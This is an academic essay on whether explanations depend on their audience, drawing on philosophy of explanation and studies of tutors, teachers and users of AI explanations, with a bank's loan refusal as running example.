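Kim's position was less settled than this suggests. Lee McIntyre quotes earlier work in which Kim calls explanation "an epistemological affair", and argues that this work is inconsistent with what Kim wrote later.

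Some philosophers go further and say that the causes themselves are the explanations, and that sentences and diagrams only describe them. On this extreme form of the ontic view, Ana's debt explained the refusal before the bank wrote to her, and would have done so even if the bank had never written. Explanations of this kind don't depend on people, but the view doesn't bear on Besold and Uckelman's argument, which is about answers. They can agree that her debt caused the refusal whether or not she knows it.

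The philosopher Carl Craver now defends a milder version, in which people judge explanatory texts partly by how accurately the texts describe the causes. Interventionists, who take a related approach, hold that when X explains Y, changing X can predictably produce, prevent or alter Y. Many of them add that explaining something by providing a model also means understanding it. Siegel rejects this added claim in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*. Rejecting it would allow a model to explain an event that no one understands.

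### Information for whom?

Once explanations are texts that carry information about causes, the person comes back in. Povich, in *Information and Explanation*, sets out the difficulty as three claims that can't all be true:

1. To explain something is to convey information about it.
2. What information a text conveys depends on what the person receiving it already knows.
3. Some models explain, whatever any particular person happens to know.

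The three claims can't all be true. If a model explains by conveying information, and what it conveys depends on what someone already knows, then no model explains independently of a person, as the third claim says some do. Yet each claim looks reasonable alone. David Lewis, among others, held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, in the sense of ruling out some of the ways it could have come about. And when scientists say that the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for how a nerve cell fires, explains the nerve impulse, they don't mean that it explains the impulse to a particular group of people.

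For the second claim, Povich uses a shell game from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A peanut is under one of four shells. Alice knows that it isn't under the first or the second, and Bob knows nothing. Both then see that the third shell is empty. If the possibilities are equally likely, the information each of them gets, in bits, is the logarithm to base 2 of the number of possibilities before divided by the number after:

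- Alice goes from two possibilities to one and gets log₂(2/1) = 1 bit.
- Bob goes from four possibilities to three and gets log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits.

They also learn different things. Alice now knows that the peanut is under the fourth shell, and Bob knows only that it isn't under the third.

The same calculation applies to the bank's customers. If Ana thought her three possible situations equally likely, hearing that her debt is too high leaves two of them and gives her log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.585 bits. The debt figure alone gives Ben no information, because he already knew it. If he thought the two possible rules equally likely, hearing which one the bank applies gives him 1 bit but gives Ana no information.

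One could object that Alice and Bob receive the same information but draw different conclusions from it. If that is right, the second claim is false and the puzzle disappears. Povich answers with an argument from Andrea Scarantino. Suppose Alice bets on the fourth shell and Bob doesn't. The obvious reason is that Alice got more information from the empty shell. Anyone who says they got the same information needs a separate theory of how information combines with what people already know to produce their behaviour. This is a reason to prefer the relative notion of information, but it doesn't prove the other notion wrong. Povich assumes that information is relative and notes that some philosophers deny it.

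### A standard audience

Povich resolves the puzzle by separating two notions. A model is an explanation-to when it informs a particular person, given what she knows. It is an explanation simpliciter (without qualification) when it informs relative to "total scientific background knowledge", everything that the scientific community currently knows. In symbols, let C be a set that contains some but not all of the possible causal histories of the event. A model M explains the event to a person A when

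P(C | M and K_A) = 1, but P(C | K_A) < 1,

where K_A is her background knowledge without M. Replacing K_A with the knowledge of the scientific community gives explanation simpliciter. A weaker version only requires M to make C more probable.

The words "without M" matter because if the background included the model, the model would stop explaining as soon as scientists accepted it. The debt figure can likewise count as an explanation to Cleo, who already knows it, if we subtract it from her background knowledge. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, by contrast, there is nothing left to explain to her.

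Povich accepts the odd consequence that the Hodgkin-Huxley model would not have been an explanation in the Middle Ages, because nobody then could have extracted any information from it. He considers using all truths as the background instead, but objects that some explanations would then never be of use to anyone. That option seems to have a worse problem, because the set of all truths already includes what caused the event. Relative to that set, a model has nothing left to rule out unless someone first removes every other truth that implies the model's claims.

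Hu suggests a different audience. He starts from Hempel's apparent views that explanation aims to give understanding, that whether it does so depends on the person, and that whether a scientific explanation is good does not. To make these views consistent, Hu introduces ideal scientists. They are puzzled about an event before they hear the explanation. They can tell whether each statement in it is true and whether the event follows from those statements, and they can apply its laws elsewhere. If an explanation makes one of them understand, it makes them all understand. On Hu's account, a scientific explanation is objectively good if it would enable these scientists to understand, even if many real people would not. Hu admits that Hempel never made this argument.

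Neither proposal removes the audience the way a realist would want. Povich replaces the individual person with a standard audience. He even says that if a scientific community can literally know things as a group, explanation simpliciter is a kind of explanation-to, with the community in the place of the person. Scientists are the obvious audience for the nerve impulse, but not for Ana's loan, since the scientific community knows nothing about her file or the bank's rule. An auditor might choose a trained loan officer as the standard reader, while a consumer group might choose an average customer, and the facts about the loan don't determine which of them is right.

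Hu's ideal scientists remove the differences between people only because he defines them as readers who recognise true premises and valid steps. Those are Hempel's conditions, and the imaginary readers add little to them. They don't settle the pendulum case either. Hu thinks they would understand the pendulum's length from the time of its swing, because he takes understanding to mean seeing an event as an instance of a general pattern. Someone who thinks understanding requires knowing the cause will imagine ideal scientists who are still puzzled.

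### How people use the word

Povich bases his third claim partly on ordinary judgement, saying that laypeople and scientists often call a model an explanation without having an audience in mind. Other philosophers say that a computer simulation too complex for anyone to follow would still be an explanation. *Explanatory anti-psychologism overturned by lay and scientific case classifications* (Waskan, Harmon and colleagues, 2014) describes a meeting of about forty people, most of them presumably philosophers, where someone asked whether such a simulation has to produce understanding to explain, and only one person raised a hand to say yes.

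They then put the question to people outside philosophy. Participants read about a scientist who had built a model of gamma-ray bursts. In one version, he came to understand the bursts through the model. In another, nobody had understood them yet, but a competent scientist who studied the model would. In a third, the model was too complex for anyone ever to understand the bursts through it. People agreed more strongly that the model "constitutes an explanation" when someone had understood the bursts. Later experiments found a similar pattern among scientists.

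The middle version is less clear than the other two. Waskan and colleagues checked what readers had understood, and 85% of the first version's readers said the model was simple enough for other scientists to understand the bursts, while 82% of the third version's readers said it was too complex. Only 58% of the middle version's readers said it was simple enough, and 27% said it was too complex. Some readers of this version may have given low ratings because they thought nobody would ever understand it.

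An earlier study from the same research group gives fuller figures. Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues, in *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*, had 259 people read three stories each, about the origin of life, colour experience or gamma-ray bursts. They rated how far they agreed that a text was an explanation, from −3 to +3. Some of the average ratings were:

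| What the story says about the text | Fewer than five college science courses | Five or more |
|---|---|---|
| True, and specialists can understand it | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| Specialists can understand it, but it turns out to be false | −0.14 | 0.09 |
| Only beings with better memory and attention could understand it | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Too complex for anyone to understand | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| Describes properties too strange for anyone to understand | −0.86 | −1.10 |

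Both groups gave lower ratings to texts that nobody could understand. Among people with more science training, the difference passed the researchers' strict test of significance for the strange properties but narrowly missed it for the complex text, with fewer than thirty responses on each side of that comparison. Truth also mattered, at least to people with less training, who rated the false text well below the true one. The low averages are not far below the middle of the scale, so people leaned against calling such texts explanations but didn't firmly reject them.

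Later experiments used an explanation that anyone could follow. In the story, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase production and so raise carbon emissions by 25%. Versions of the story differed in whether each man understood why this would harm the environment. The 382 participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether the vice-president had offered the chairman an explanation. The average rating was 4.83 when the chairman understood and 3.89 when he didn't. The vice-president's understanding made a bigger difference, with averages of 5.26 when he understood and 3.50 when he didn't. Besold and Uckelman's account gives no reason to expect the vice-president's understanding to matter, because the account concerns only the person who receives the explanation.

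The same researchers looked for a known bias, in which people credit someone with more knowledge of a side effect when it breaks a rule than when it doesn't. In an experiment with 292 people, where the story left open who understood what, people were also more willing to say that the vice-president had given an explanation when the side effect broke a rule. When the story made clear who understood, this difference almost vanished, with averages of 4.40 and 4.33. People had probably been guessing who understood and using that guess to judge whether the vice-president had given an explanation.

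But these participants were judging whether one man had offered an explanation *to another*, and Hempel already agrees that this depends on the people involved. The question about whether a model "constitutes an explanation" tests his view better, and the evidence from that question is moderate. Hempel could also reply that he wanted a concept that would be useful in science, not a definition of how people ordinarily use "explain", and a survey can't show that he was wrong to want it. Povich can't give that reply as easily, because he uses ordinary judgements to support his third claim.

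### What remains of the first premise

If the realist is right, Besold and Uckelman's first premise is true only of explanation-to. They could still say that the bank's "no" explains almost nothing to the applicant, but not that this stops it from being an explanation. An explanation could also be correct before anyone had understood it. An auditor who knew nothing about the customer could find that a bank's letter gives the wrong cause, which is the kind of error that measures of faithfulness are meant to catch.

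The rest of their argument is less affected, because it was about explanation-to from the start. Its third step concerns whether something is an explanation *for someone else*, and its fourth whether one answer explains a decision *to everyone*. Hempel's model doesn't conflict with either. A refused applicant is also asking for explanation-to. The bank may have its rule, her record and the reasoning that connects them on file, but she may still not know whether to pay down her debt.

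## What an outsider can know about another person's understanding

According to Besold and Uckelman, when an applicant has read the bank's letter, nobody else can determine whether she knows why the bank refused her, because epistemic states are private.

A state can belong to one person and still be known to others. Nobody else can have a patient's toothache, but a dentist can usually find out that she has it and which tooth is causing it. The same is true of much of what people know and don't know. Ana's ignorance of her record is hers alone, but a clerk who knows that the bank has never shown her the record has good reason to think she hasn't seen it, and he can also ask her.

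Other people can observe causes of a person's beliefs, such as what she has read or heard, and their effects on what she says, asks and does. If Ana pays down her debt the week after the letter arrives, the clerk has some evidence that she understood it, but not proof, because she might have planned to pay anyway. Behaviour never strictly guarantees what is going on in someone's mind, or even that she has one, which philosophers call the problem of other minds. If Besold and Uckelman's argument rested on this problem, it would prove too much, because in the same strict sense no one can determine whether the applicant reads German or is annoyed with the bank. The bank would then have no more reason to worry about its explanations than about the language of its letters.

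The third step therefore depends on what "determine" means. If it means knowing for certain, the step is plausible, but a bank that isn't certain could still be right about 99 customers in 100. If it means judging correctly on good evidence, the step is a claim about how well people judge each other.

"Determine" can also mean "decide". The bank can't turn its letter into an explanation by declaring it one. In this sense, the third step follows from the first premise, and "private" only has to mean that the state belongs to the applicant. This is a fair objection to a firm that thinks it has explained a decision because it has sent a letter, but the firm may still be able to find out whether the letter explained the decision to the applicant.

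### What the conditions leave private

Outsiders can check most of what Besold and Uckelman themselves require of an explanation. An auditor can find out whether the letter is approximately true by comparing it with the bank's rule and the applicant's record. The auditor can do this better than the applicant, who can't see how the bank applies its rule. Outsiders can also learn a good deal about whether the applicant can act in a more informed way, for example by asking her which of several changes to her finances would get her the loan. Relevance is harder to check because it depends on her purpose. She can usually state it, but she may prefer not to if she suspects the bank of discrimination and is collecting evidence.

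Towards the end of their paper, Besold and Uckelman turn these conditions into four requirements for the explanations that AI systems give:

- Communicative effectiveness: the user understands the explanation and its consequences well enough to deal with the system better from then on.
- Sufficient accuracy, which needn't be perfect.
- Sufficient truth, which needn't be perfect either.
- Epistemic satisfaction: the user has the impression that her search for an explanation has succeeded.

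Only the last of these requirements is a feeling. The paper says the others mostly cover what the user needs, but that she must also believe she has found what she was looking for.

They also approve of a criterion that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A system that learns from data meets his highest standard if it makes its user understand what it has learned, so that the two together perform better than a user who studied only the data. Anyone can measure the improvement by comparing scores. A comparison between groups doesn't show whether a particular user understood, but adopting this criterion would be strange if nobody could ever tell whether an explanation had worked.

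So what stays private is mainly the sense of having received an answer, and the applicant can report even that. Besold and Uckelman's reason for requiring this sense is also open to doubt. They cite an earlier paper, which Besold co-wrote, that objects to requiring explanations to produce confidence and trust, because these depend on users' attitudes, past experiences and culture. Satisfaction depends on the same things. An incurious customer might be satisfied to hear that the algorithm outputted a "no", while a very suspicious one might never be satisfied. On this account, nothing the bank wrote could be an explanation for the suspicious customer, however much she learned from it.

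### Mary and the wet floor

Whether an answer explains something to a person is one question, and whether somebody else believes that it does is another. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, give a formal account that keeps them apart. (Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to oneself and to others.)

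In their example, Mary, Bob and Tom shared a house. While Tom was away, Mary and Bob found a hole in the roof and called a handyman. Before he came, it rained overnight and the floor got wet. Bob slept in a windowless room and didn't notice the rain. Tom came home that night and noticed the rain, but he hadn't heard about the hole. All three believed that rain and a hole in the roof together make the floor wet. In the morning Mary told Bob that it had rained, and she told Tom that there was a hole in the roof.

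According to Shvo and colleagues, a statement α explains β for agent *j* if, once *j* has revised his beliefs to take in α, he believes β and his beliefs are still consistent. In symbols:

Expl(*j*, α, β) means [α]ⱼ(Bⱼβ ∧ ¬Bⱼ⊥)

Here Bⱼ means "*j* believes that", [α]ⱼ means "after *j* revises his beliefs by α", and ⊥ is a contradiction. The definition uses revision because an answer may conflict with what someone already thinks. For example, Bob believed it hadn't rained, and he has to give up that belief when Mary tells him it had.

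Mary's opinion about this is a separate statement, Bᵢ Expl(*j*, α, β), with Mary as *i* and Bob as *j*. It can be false. Shvo and colleagues call an explainer *i* adequate with respect to *j* and β if her opinion is always correct, that is, if for every α:

Bᵢ Expl(*j*, α, β) if and only if Expl(*j*, α, β)

They then describe three ways in which Mary could be wrong about Bob.

| What Mary wrongly believes | What she tells Bob | What happens |
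|---|---|---|
| Bob doesn't know about the hole, because she has forgotten that he found it with her. | It rained, and there is a hole in the roof. | The answer works, but half of it is old news. |
| Bob knows about the rain but not the hole, because she has confused him with Tom. | There is a hole in the roof. | The answer fails, because Bob still doesn't know that it rained. |
| Bob already knows that the floor is wet. | Nothing. | Bob gets no explanation, although he needs one. |

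When Mary forgets that Bob knows about the hole, she isn't adequate, because she wrongly thinks that the rain alone wouldn't explain the floor to him. She still succeeds, because an explainer only has to find one answer that works, and adequacy requires more than that. But it doesn't require her to know Bob's whole mind. She could be wrong about his politics and his taste in music and still be adequate about the floor.

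Adequacy is also a matter of being right, and Mary can be right without being certain of it. The third step could mean that nobody is ever adequate with respect to another person, but the ownership of beliefs doesn't imply that. It could also mean that nobody can be certain of being adequate, which is probably true but much less alarming. Shvo and colleagues suggest that an explainer whose listener hasn't understood should find out more, for instance by asking him questions.

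Shvo and colleagues' definition of explanation describes how someone comes to believe *that* the floor is wet, when he may want to know *why*. This doesn't matter in the example, because Mary thinks that neither Bob nor Tom knows about the floor yet. But a loan applicant already knows that the bank refused her. She will go on believing it after hearing any remark that fits with her other beliefs, so "the bank opens at nine" would count as explaining the refusal. Gärdenfors avoided this problem by judging an answer against what the person believed before she learned of the event, and the same fix should work here. The definition also doesn't require truth. If Mary falsely told Bob that Tom had poured water all over the floor, that would count as an explanation too, although they prefer explanations that the explainer believes. Neither problem affects the idea of adequacy, which works equally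 well with a better definition of explaining something to someone.

### Tutors who assume the best

Experiments are needed to find out how often explainers correctly judge, in practice, whether someone has understood. One-to-one tutors should have a good chance of doing so, because they can watch and question a single student throughout the session.

Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997), in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, studied 11 undergraduates in biology or nursing who each taught two eighth-graders about blood circulation. Each tutor taught the first student however they liked, but could only prompt the second to explain things, without giving any information about the subject. Twice during each session, the student drew and talked about the path of blood through the body, and the tutor drew and described what they thought the student believed. Because of equipment failure, the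 results cover only 15 pairs, 5 from the ordinary sessions and 10 from the prompting sessions.

Students missed 46% of the 38 correct pieces of knowledge on the researchers' list, and tutors recognised 63% of these gaps. Tutors were much worse at noticing false beliefs. They detected only 7% of those that students revealed, and none in the ordinary sessions.

Jeong and colleagues also sorted the drawings into seven common models of the circulation. Tutors identified the student's model correctly 53% of the time. They were right 82% of the time when the student had the most correct model, but only 15% of the time when the student had any other. These percentages imply that about 57% of the students' models were the most correct one. A tutor who always guessed the most correct model would therefore have done slightly better than the real tutors.

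Tutors recognised 70% of the gaps in the prompting sessions and 54% in the ordinary sessions. It makes sense that people learn more about a student's beliefs by listening than by lecturing. But the prompting session always came second, so practice may also have helped, and five pairs is a very small sample.

A later German experiment had a similar result. Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues (2010), in *Do Tutors’ Content Knowledge and Beliefs About Learning Influence Their Assessment*, paired 22 biology students with 22 seventh-graders they had never met. Each pair worked through a text about blood circulation, sentence by sentence. The pupil then answered 25 multiple-choice questions designed to reveal misconceptions, and the tutor predicted each answer.

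Pupils understood 49% of the concepts correctly, misunderstood 43%, and said they didn't know the rest. Tutors expected them to understand 58% and misunderstand 26%. Tutors predicted the pupil's exact answer to 43% of the questions. Here too, they could have done better without knowing anything about the pupil, since always predicting the correct answer would have been right 49% of the time. The pupils' drawings showed that 36% had a correct model of the circulation, but tutors credited 82% with one.

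The researchers could identify the pupils' misconceptions from how they drew and explained the path of the blood. The tutors mostly seem to have assumed instead that pupils now believed what they had read in the text and heard from the tutor. A bank makes the same assumption if it treats a customer as informed because it has sent her a letter.

Expertise could make people better or worse at judging what someone else understands. Among the German tutors, those who knew more about the circulation judged their pupils more accurately, with correlations of .47 for the questions and .48 for the drawings. But Tullis and Feder (2022) found that learning can reduce accuracy. In four experiments, people studied trivia facts over several rounds and estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer. When they had to answer each question themselves before estimating, studying made their estimates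 less accurate overall and left people worse at telling easy questions from hard ones.

The two results may be compatible. Someone who has just learned the answer to a trivia question loses a useful clue, namely whether she could have answered it herself. Someone who understands the circulation better may recognise more of the ways a pupil can get it wrong. But Herppich and colleagues studied only 22 tutors and did not experimentally control what the tutors knew, so their correlations are only weak evidence.

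### Knowing a student and knowing what she understood

Research on schoolteachers seems more encouraging. Most of it compares teachers' judgments of their students' achievement with test scores. *Teachers' judgment accuracy* (Kaufmann, 2024) reports that Südkamp and colleagues combined 75 such studies in 2012 and found an average correlation of .63, with a median of .53. Individual results ranged from −.03 to .84, according to *Absolute and Relative Judgment Accuracy*, a study of early childhood teachers. Teachers were more accurate when they knew what the researchers would compare their judgments with, and when they judged something very specific.

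In *Teachers' judgment accuracy*, Kaufmann also combined the older studies with newer ones, 122 in all, covering almost 86,000 students. The average correlation between teachers' judgments and students' test scores was .58, or .65 after correcting for measurement error in both. A correlation of .58 means that the judgments account for about a third of the variation in scores, so they are far from certain but much better than guesses.

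However, these correlations mainly show how well teachers rank their students. A teacher who overestimated everyone by the same amount would still have a perfect correlation. And a teacher can know that Anna is a better reader than Paul without knowing whether Anna understood the text she read this morning. Someone who has just explained something needs to know whether the listener understood that particular explanation.

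*Teachers’ monitoring of students’ text comprehension* (Engelen, Camp and colleagues, 2018) tested how accurately teachers of 14 Dutch primary-school classes could judge their students' understanding of texts. Sixth-graders read six short texts on topics such as elephants and Egypt, and judged how well they had learned each one. Some wrote keywords or a summary before judging. Their teachers, who had taught the class for nine months on average, made the same judgment for each student and text, and could see any keywords or summaries. The students then answered five questions on each text.

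The researchers measured accuracy on a scale where 1 means a student always scored higher on the texts the judge had rated higher, and 0 means the ratings did not predict the scores. The teachers' accuracy was −.02. Seeing students' keywords or summaries made no reliable difference. In a second experiment, teachers saw the written work without names, so they couldn't rely on what they already thought of a student. They did a little better with keywords (.23) but not with summaries (−.10).

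The tests may partly explain the teachers' poor predictions. Each text had only five questions, and students' answers were not very consistent, so the scores were a rough measure of understanding. Even a perfect judge of understanding would have predicted them imperfectly. Still, the teachers could see the texts and the test questions, and they knew the children well. Their general knowledge of a student didn't help them tell which texts that student had understood.

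### Telling an expert what someone knows

Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2004), in *Can Experts Benefit from Information about a Layperson’s Knowledge*, gave some explainers information about another person's epistemic state. If the trouble were that nobody can have access to such a state, that information shouldn't have been available to help them.

The researchers paired 60 advanced computer science students, who acted as experts, with 60 psychology or humanities students, who acted as clients. Expert and client sat in separate rooms and communicated by text. Each client sent six prepared questions, such as why a printer printed only one part of a web page with several frames, and could write back as often as they liked. Beforehand, the researchers had tested what each client knew about computers, the internet and two technical terms related to each question.

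Some experts saw their client's results as ratings on a five-point scale. Others saw no results. A third group saw results drawn at random from earlier clients, without knowing that these results were wrong. Raters used a scale from 0 to 3 to score the clients' knowledge of each question before and after the exchange.

| Average result | Client's own data | No data | Data drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
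| Gain in the client's score | 1.52 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Questions the client sent back | 2.15 | 4.35 | 4.70 |
| Questions about something she hadn't understood | 1.75 | 3.80 | 3.85 |

The random data didn't help, which rules out the simpler explanation that any form about the client helps by reminding the expert that clients aren't experts. The main statistical test in effect compared the clients' own data with the random data, so the evidence is strongest for that difference, but the gap between correct data and no data is also large.

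A few crude ratings were therefore enough to help a stranger explain things better. They didn't tell the expert what the client was thinking, and the explanations still didn't always work. Clients whose experts had the right data finished with an average score of 1.97, where 2 meant a roughly correct answer. But the result makes it hard to maintain that privacy is what usually defeats explainers. More often they lack information that they could have obtained. (The same idea lies behind systems that estimate what their users know.)

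### Whether she can settle it herself

What people say about their own background knowledge can be useful to an explainer. In an earlier experiment by Nückles and Stürz, the experts saw clients' ratings of their own computer knowledge instead of test results. These clients also learned more than clients whose experts had no information, and wrote back half as often.

People's reports of whether they have just understood something are less reliable than their answers to questions about it. Person, Graesser and colleagues analysed 44 sessions in which graduate students tutored undergraduates on difficult topics in research methods. Students' replies to questions such as "Do you understand?" were very misleading. The quality of their answers to the tutor's questions was the best guide to what they understood, while the quality of the questions they asked was a weak guide. Some students may have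 said yes out of politeness, and others may have sincerely believed that they understood.

The Dutch sixth-graders gave their judgments to a computer, so they had no reason to be polite, but they judged their own understanding with an accuracy of .10, hardly better than their teachers did. Adults did somewhat better in an earlier experiment that Engelen and colleagues cite. Their accuracy was .27 when they judged their understanding of texts without help, and about .70 when they first waited and then wrote down keywords from memory.

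That improvement is the best evidence here that something private matters. Researchers think people judge better after writing keywords because they notice how easily the text comes back to them. Nobody else can observe that ease directly, and a teacher who reads the finished list may see no sign of it. But this ease is only evidence, and the person who experiences it can misread it.

People also overestimate how well they understand things they have used all their lives. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because many discovered that they couldn't fill in the steps. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory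 depth. Ratings fell much less when people had to recount the plot of a film or describe how to do something, so the drop wasn't just a general loss of confidence.

The philosopher J. D. Trout drew a broader conclusion in the same year. He argued that the feeling of understanding often comes from overconfidence and hindsight, the tendency to think, after learning of an event, that one could have predicted it. Scientists can have this feeling about a false theory, so he thought it a poor reason for accepting an explanation. Someone who asks for the reasons behind a decision is particularly at risk of hindsight, since she already knows the outcome.

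Shvo and colleagues' definition of adequacy allows for such mistakes, since it doesn't require the explainer and the explainee to be different people. Bob would be inadequate with respect to himself if he wrongly thought an answer would explain the wet floor to him. Likewise, the applicant can feel sure she has understood the bank's letter and then find she can't say whether paying down her debt would get her the loan. When she tries to work out the answer aloud, she and the clerk learn this from the same evidence.

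Besold and Uckelman make satisfaction necessary for an explanation but not sufficient. If she sincerely says that the letter hasn't answered her question, then on their account it isn't an explanation for her, and anyone who hears her and has good reason to believe her can know that. The letter may still have failed to explain even if she says that it answered her question.

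## Testing an explanation on the people it is for

A bank can test a new kind of refusal letter on some customers before sending it to everyone, using the four requirements for AI explanations as a checklist. Besold and Uckelman treat each requirement as necessary and all four together as sufficient, so a letter that fails one doesn't explain the refusal, however well it meets the others.

| Requirement | What a test would observe | Does the customer's own verdict decide it? |
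|---|---|---|
| Communicative effectiveness | Whether she can answer questions about the decision and deal with the bank better afterwards | No |
| Sufficient accuracy | How closely the letter matches what the bank's program did | No |
| Sufficient truth | Whether the letter's statements about her and her finances are close enough to the facts | No, though she may know some of the facts |
| Epistemic satisfaction | Whether she reports that her question is answered | Yes, if she is sincere |

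Besold and Uckelman don't explain how accuracy differs from truth. In the table, the letter is accurate if it matches the program and true if it matches the world. Suppose a clerk records someone else's missed payment in a customer's file. A letter that cites the missed payment is accurate about the program but false about the customer.

The customer has some say in how much accuracy is enough, because that depends on her purpose. "About 40%" is precise enough for someone whose debt is 46% of her income, but not for someone at 40.3%. However, the customer usually can't see enough of the program to judge whether the letter meets her standard. *How do I fool you?* (2019) describes a study in which 41 domain experts said whether they would trust a decision model enough to deploy it. People found the model untrustworthy when they saw how it worked, but two of the three explanations led them to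 trust it. Their answers seemed to depend mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation.

Communicative effectiveness takes the most work to test, because someone has to choose the questions. In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) argue that an explanation is good to the extent that it enables its audience to draw the inferences that some purpose requires. A tester should therefore identify the audience, the purpose and the required inferences before writing any questions.

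Nyrup and Robinson judge an explanation by the purpose of the person evaluating it. If Mo wants his fridge repaired, whether Jill understands fridges depends on whether she can repair one, even if she doesn't want to. Besold and Uckelman use the purpose of the person who asked for the explanation. A test's result can depend on which purpose it uses. A regulator might check whether Ana can spot errors in her credit record, while Ana only wants to know how to get the loan. She could fail the regulator's test and still have the explanation she asked for.

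### Satisfaction ratings

The easiest way to test an explanation is to ask people what they thought of it. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether such ratings can distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one. Their 189 American participants chose the age at which imaginary people should claim a state pension to get the most out of it. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each one.

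One group of 63 received no explanation. Another received "placebic" explanations, which contain no new information. For example, after showing that 70 was the best age for a person to claim, the program said that claiming at 70 would pay that person the most in the long run. The third group received a reason, such as that a person with a long life ahead should claim late to get higher monthly payments. All three groups then worked through ten new cases without help.

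People who had received reasons missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for people who had received empty explanations and 2.87 years for those who had received none. The errors were reliably smaller with reasons than with empty explanations. The difference in error between reasons and no explanation was not statistically reliable (p = .07), but people with reasons did earn reliably higher bonuses for accuracy. These effects are modest, and the type of explanation accounted for about 6% of the variation in error.

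Satisfaction with the program differed by only 0.04 standard deviations between the two groups that received explanations. The researchers could only narrowly rule out a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale.

This result is a little less damning than it looks, because two of the three statements behind the satisfaction score were about enjoying the program or working with it, and people can enjoy a program without learning anything from it. Three other statements came closer to epistemic satisfaction, such as that the explanations had helped the person understand the cases. People who got reasons rated these about 0.30 standard deviations higher, but the study was too small to show whether that difference was real or negligible.

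People who made smaller errors also rated the explanations as more helpful (r = −.32 between error and rating). Shymanski and colleagues conclude that doing well makes people think better of an explanation, whatever its quality. But some explanations may have helped some people more than others, and those people may have noticed and rated them higher.

The psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues introduced the idea of placebic information in 1978, when they found that people accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences. Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to recommendation software in 2019. According to Shymanski and colleagues, the 2019 study found that empty explanations increased trust in a program that recommended healthy choices as much as real explanations did.

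Empty explanations don't always have this effect. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that explanations, some of them random, did not raise people's stated trust in any condition. They lowered trust in a classifier that was right 97% of the time and made no difference to trust in one that was right 3% of the time. This may be because people who can judge a system's answers for themselves rely less on its explanations.

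### Comprehension questions

A comprehension question has a right answer, so researchers don't have to rely on people's own reports of whether they understood. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid, Besold and colleagues, 2018) modelled its questions on school reading tests, but people read a short logic program instead of a passage of prose. One example defines an unnamed relation, *p*, which holds between two people if the first is a parent of a parent of the second. It adds that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother. The reader has to say whether *p* holds between John and Harry. It does, and anyone who notices that *p* means "grandparent" will find the question easy.

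Muggleton and colleagues define the comprehensibility of a program, for a given population, as people's average accuracy after studying it briefly. The same program can therefore be comprehensible to one population and not to another, as we would expect from Besold and Uckelman's first premise. In Muggleton and colleagues' experiments, comprehensibility also depended on how complex the program was and whether it contained relations without meaningful names.

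*Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), a study of how to order the parts of an explanation, removed each explanation before asking people two multiple-choice questions about it. The scores therefore reflect memory as well as comprehension. Leaving the explanation on the screen would remove the need for memory, but then people could copy an answer without understanding it.

Answering questions also affects how much people think they know. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of explanations for group recommendations, people rated their understanding before and after six comprehension questions, and the researchers analysed only the later ratings. That seems sensible, because Chromik and colleagues found in 2021 that users of an explained AI system rated their understanding lower after taking a test. People do the same with everyday objects such as zips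 and flush toilets.

A tester who asks a customer questions about a bank's letter needs to take the correct answers from the bank's program, not from the letter. Otherwise, if the letter gives the wrong debt limit, the customer will get full marks for repeating the mistake.

### Predicting what the system will do

Simulatability tasks do this by asking people to predict the system's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions, which Hase and Bansal distinguished in 2020. In forward simulation, a person sees a new case with its explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, she sees a case, its output and the explanation, and predicts what the system would do if the case were different. For a loan, she might predict whether the bank would have accepted Ana if her debt had been 38% of her income, which is close to what a refused applicant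 wants to know.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used forward simulation to find out how accurate an explanation has to be. They showed 200 people jagged curves. A simulated AI classified each curve as A or B, depending on whether one stretch contained a peak or a valley. A coloured heatmap marked the stretch that the AI had supposedly used, but not whether to look for a peak or a valley there. The share of the highlighted area that covered the right stretch differed between four groups. People practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. Guessing would average 50%.

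| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Average correct predictions | Standard deviation | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 of 48 |

Participants' predictions were clearly worse with heatmaps that were 70% correct (by 0.76 standard deviations) or 55% correct (by 0.87) than with fully correct ones. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So the heatmaps stopped being much use somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, at least for this task. Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the bad ones were useless or worse than having no heatmap.

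This was hard to tell from people's own ratings. With the fully correct heatmap, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At the 70% level, 40% still agreed, as did 37% at the 55% level, where most people were more or less guessing.

Successful prediction doesn't prove that someone knows why the system decided as it did. With the fully correct heatmap, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers. Only 12 named the right pattern afterwards, while 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Baer and colleagues point out that some may have understood the pattern without being able to put it into words. Others may have found a habit that worked without knowing which pattern the AI was detecting.

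Ben could do the same with the bank. If most self-employed applicants also have high debts, his theory that the bank turns down the self-employed will predict many refusals correctly. A tester can check for this by including self-employed applicants with low debts, for whom the two theories predict different decisions.

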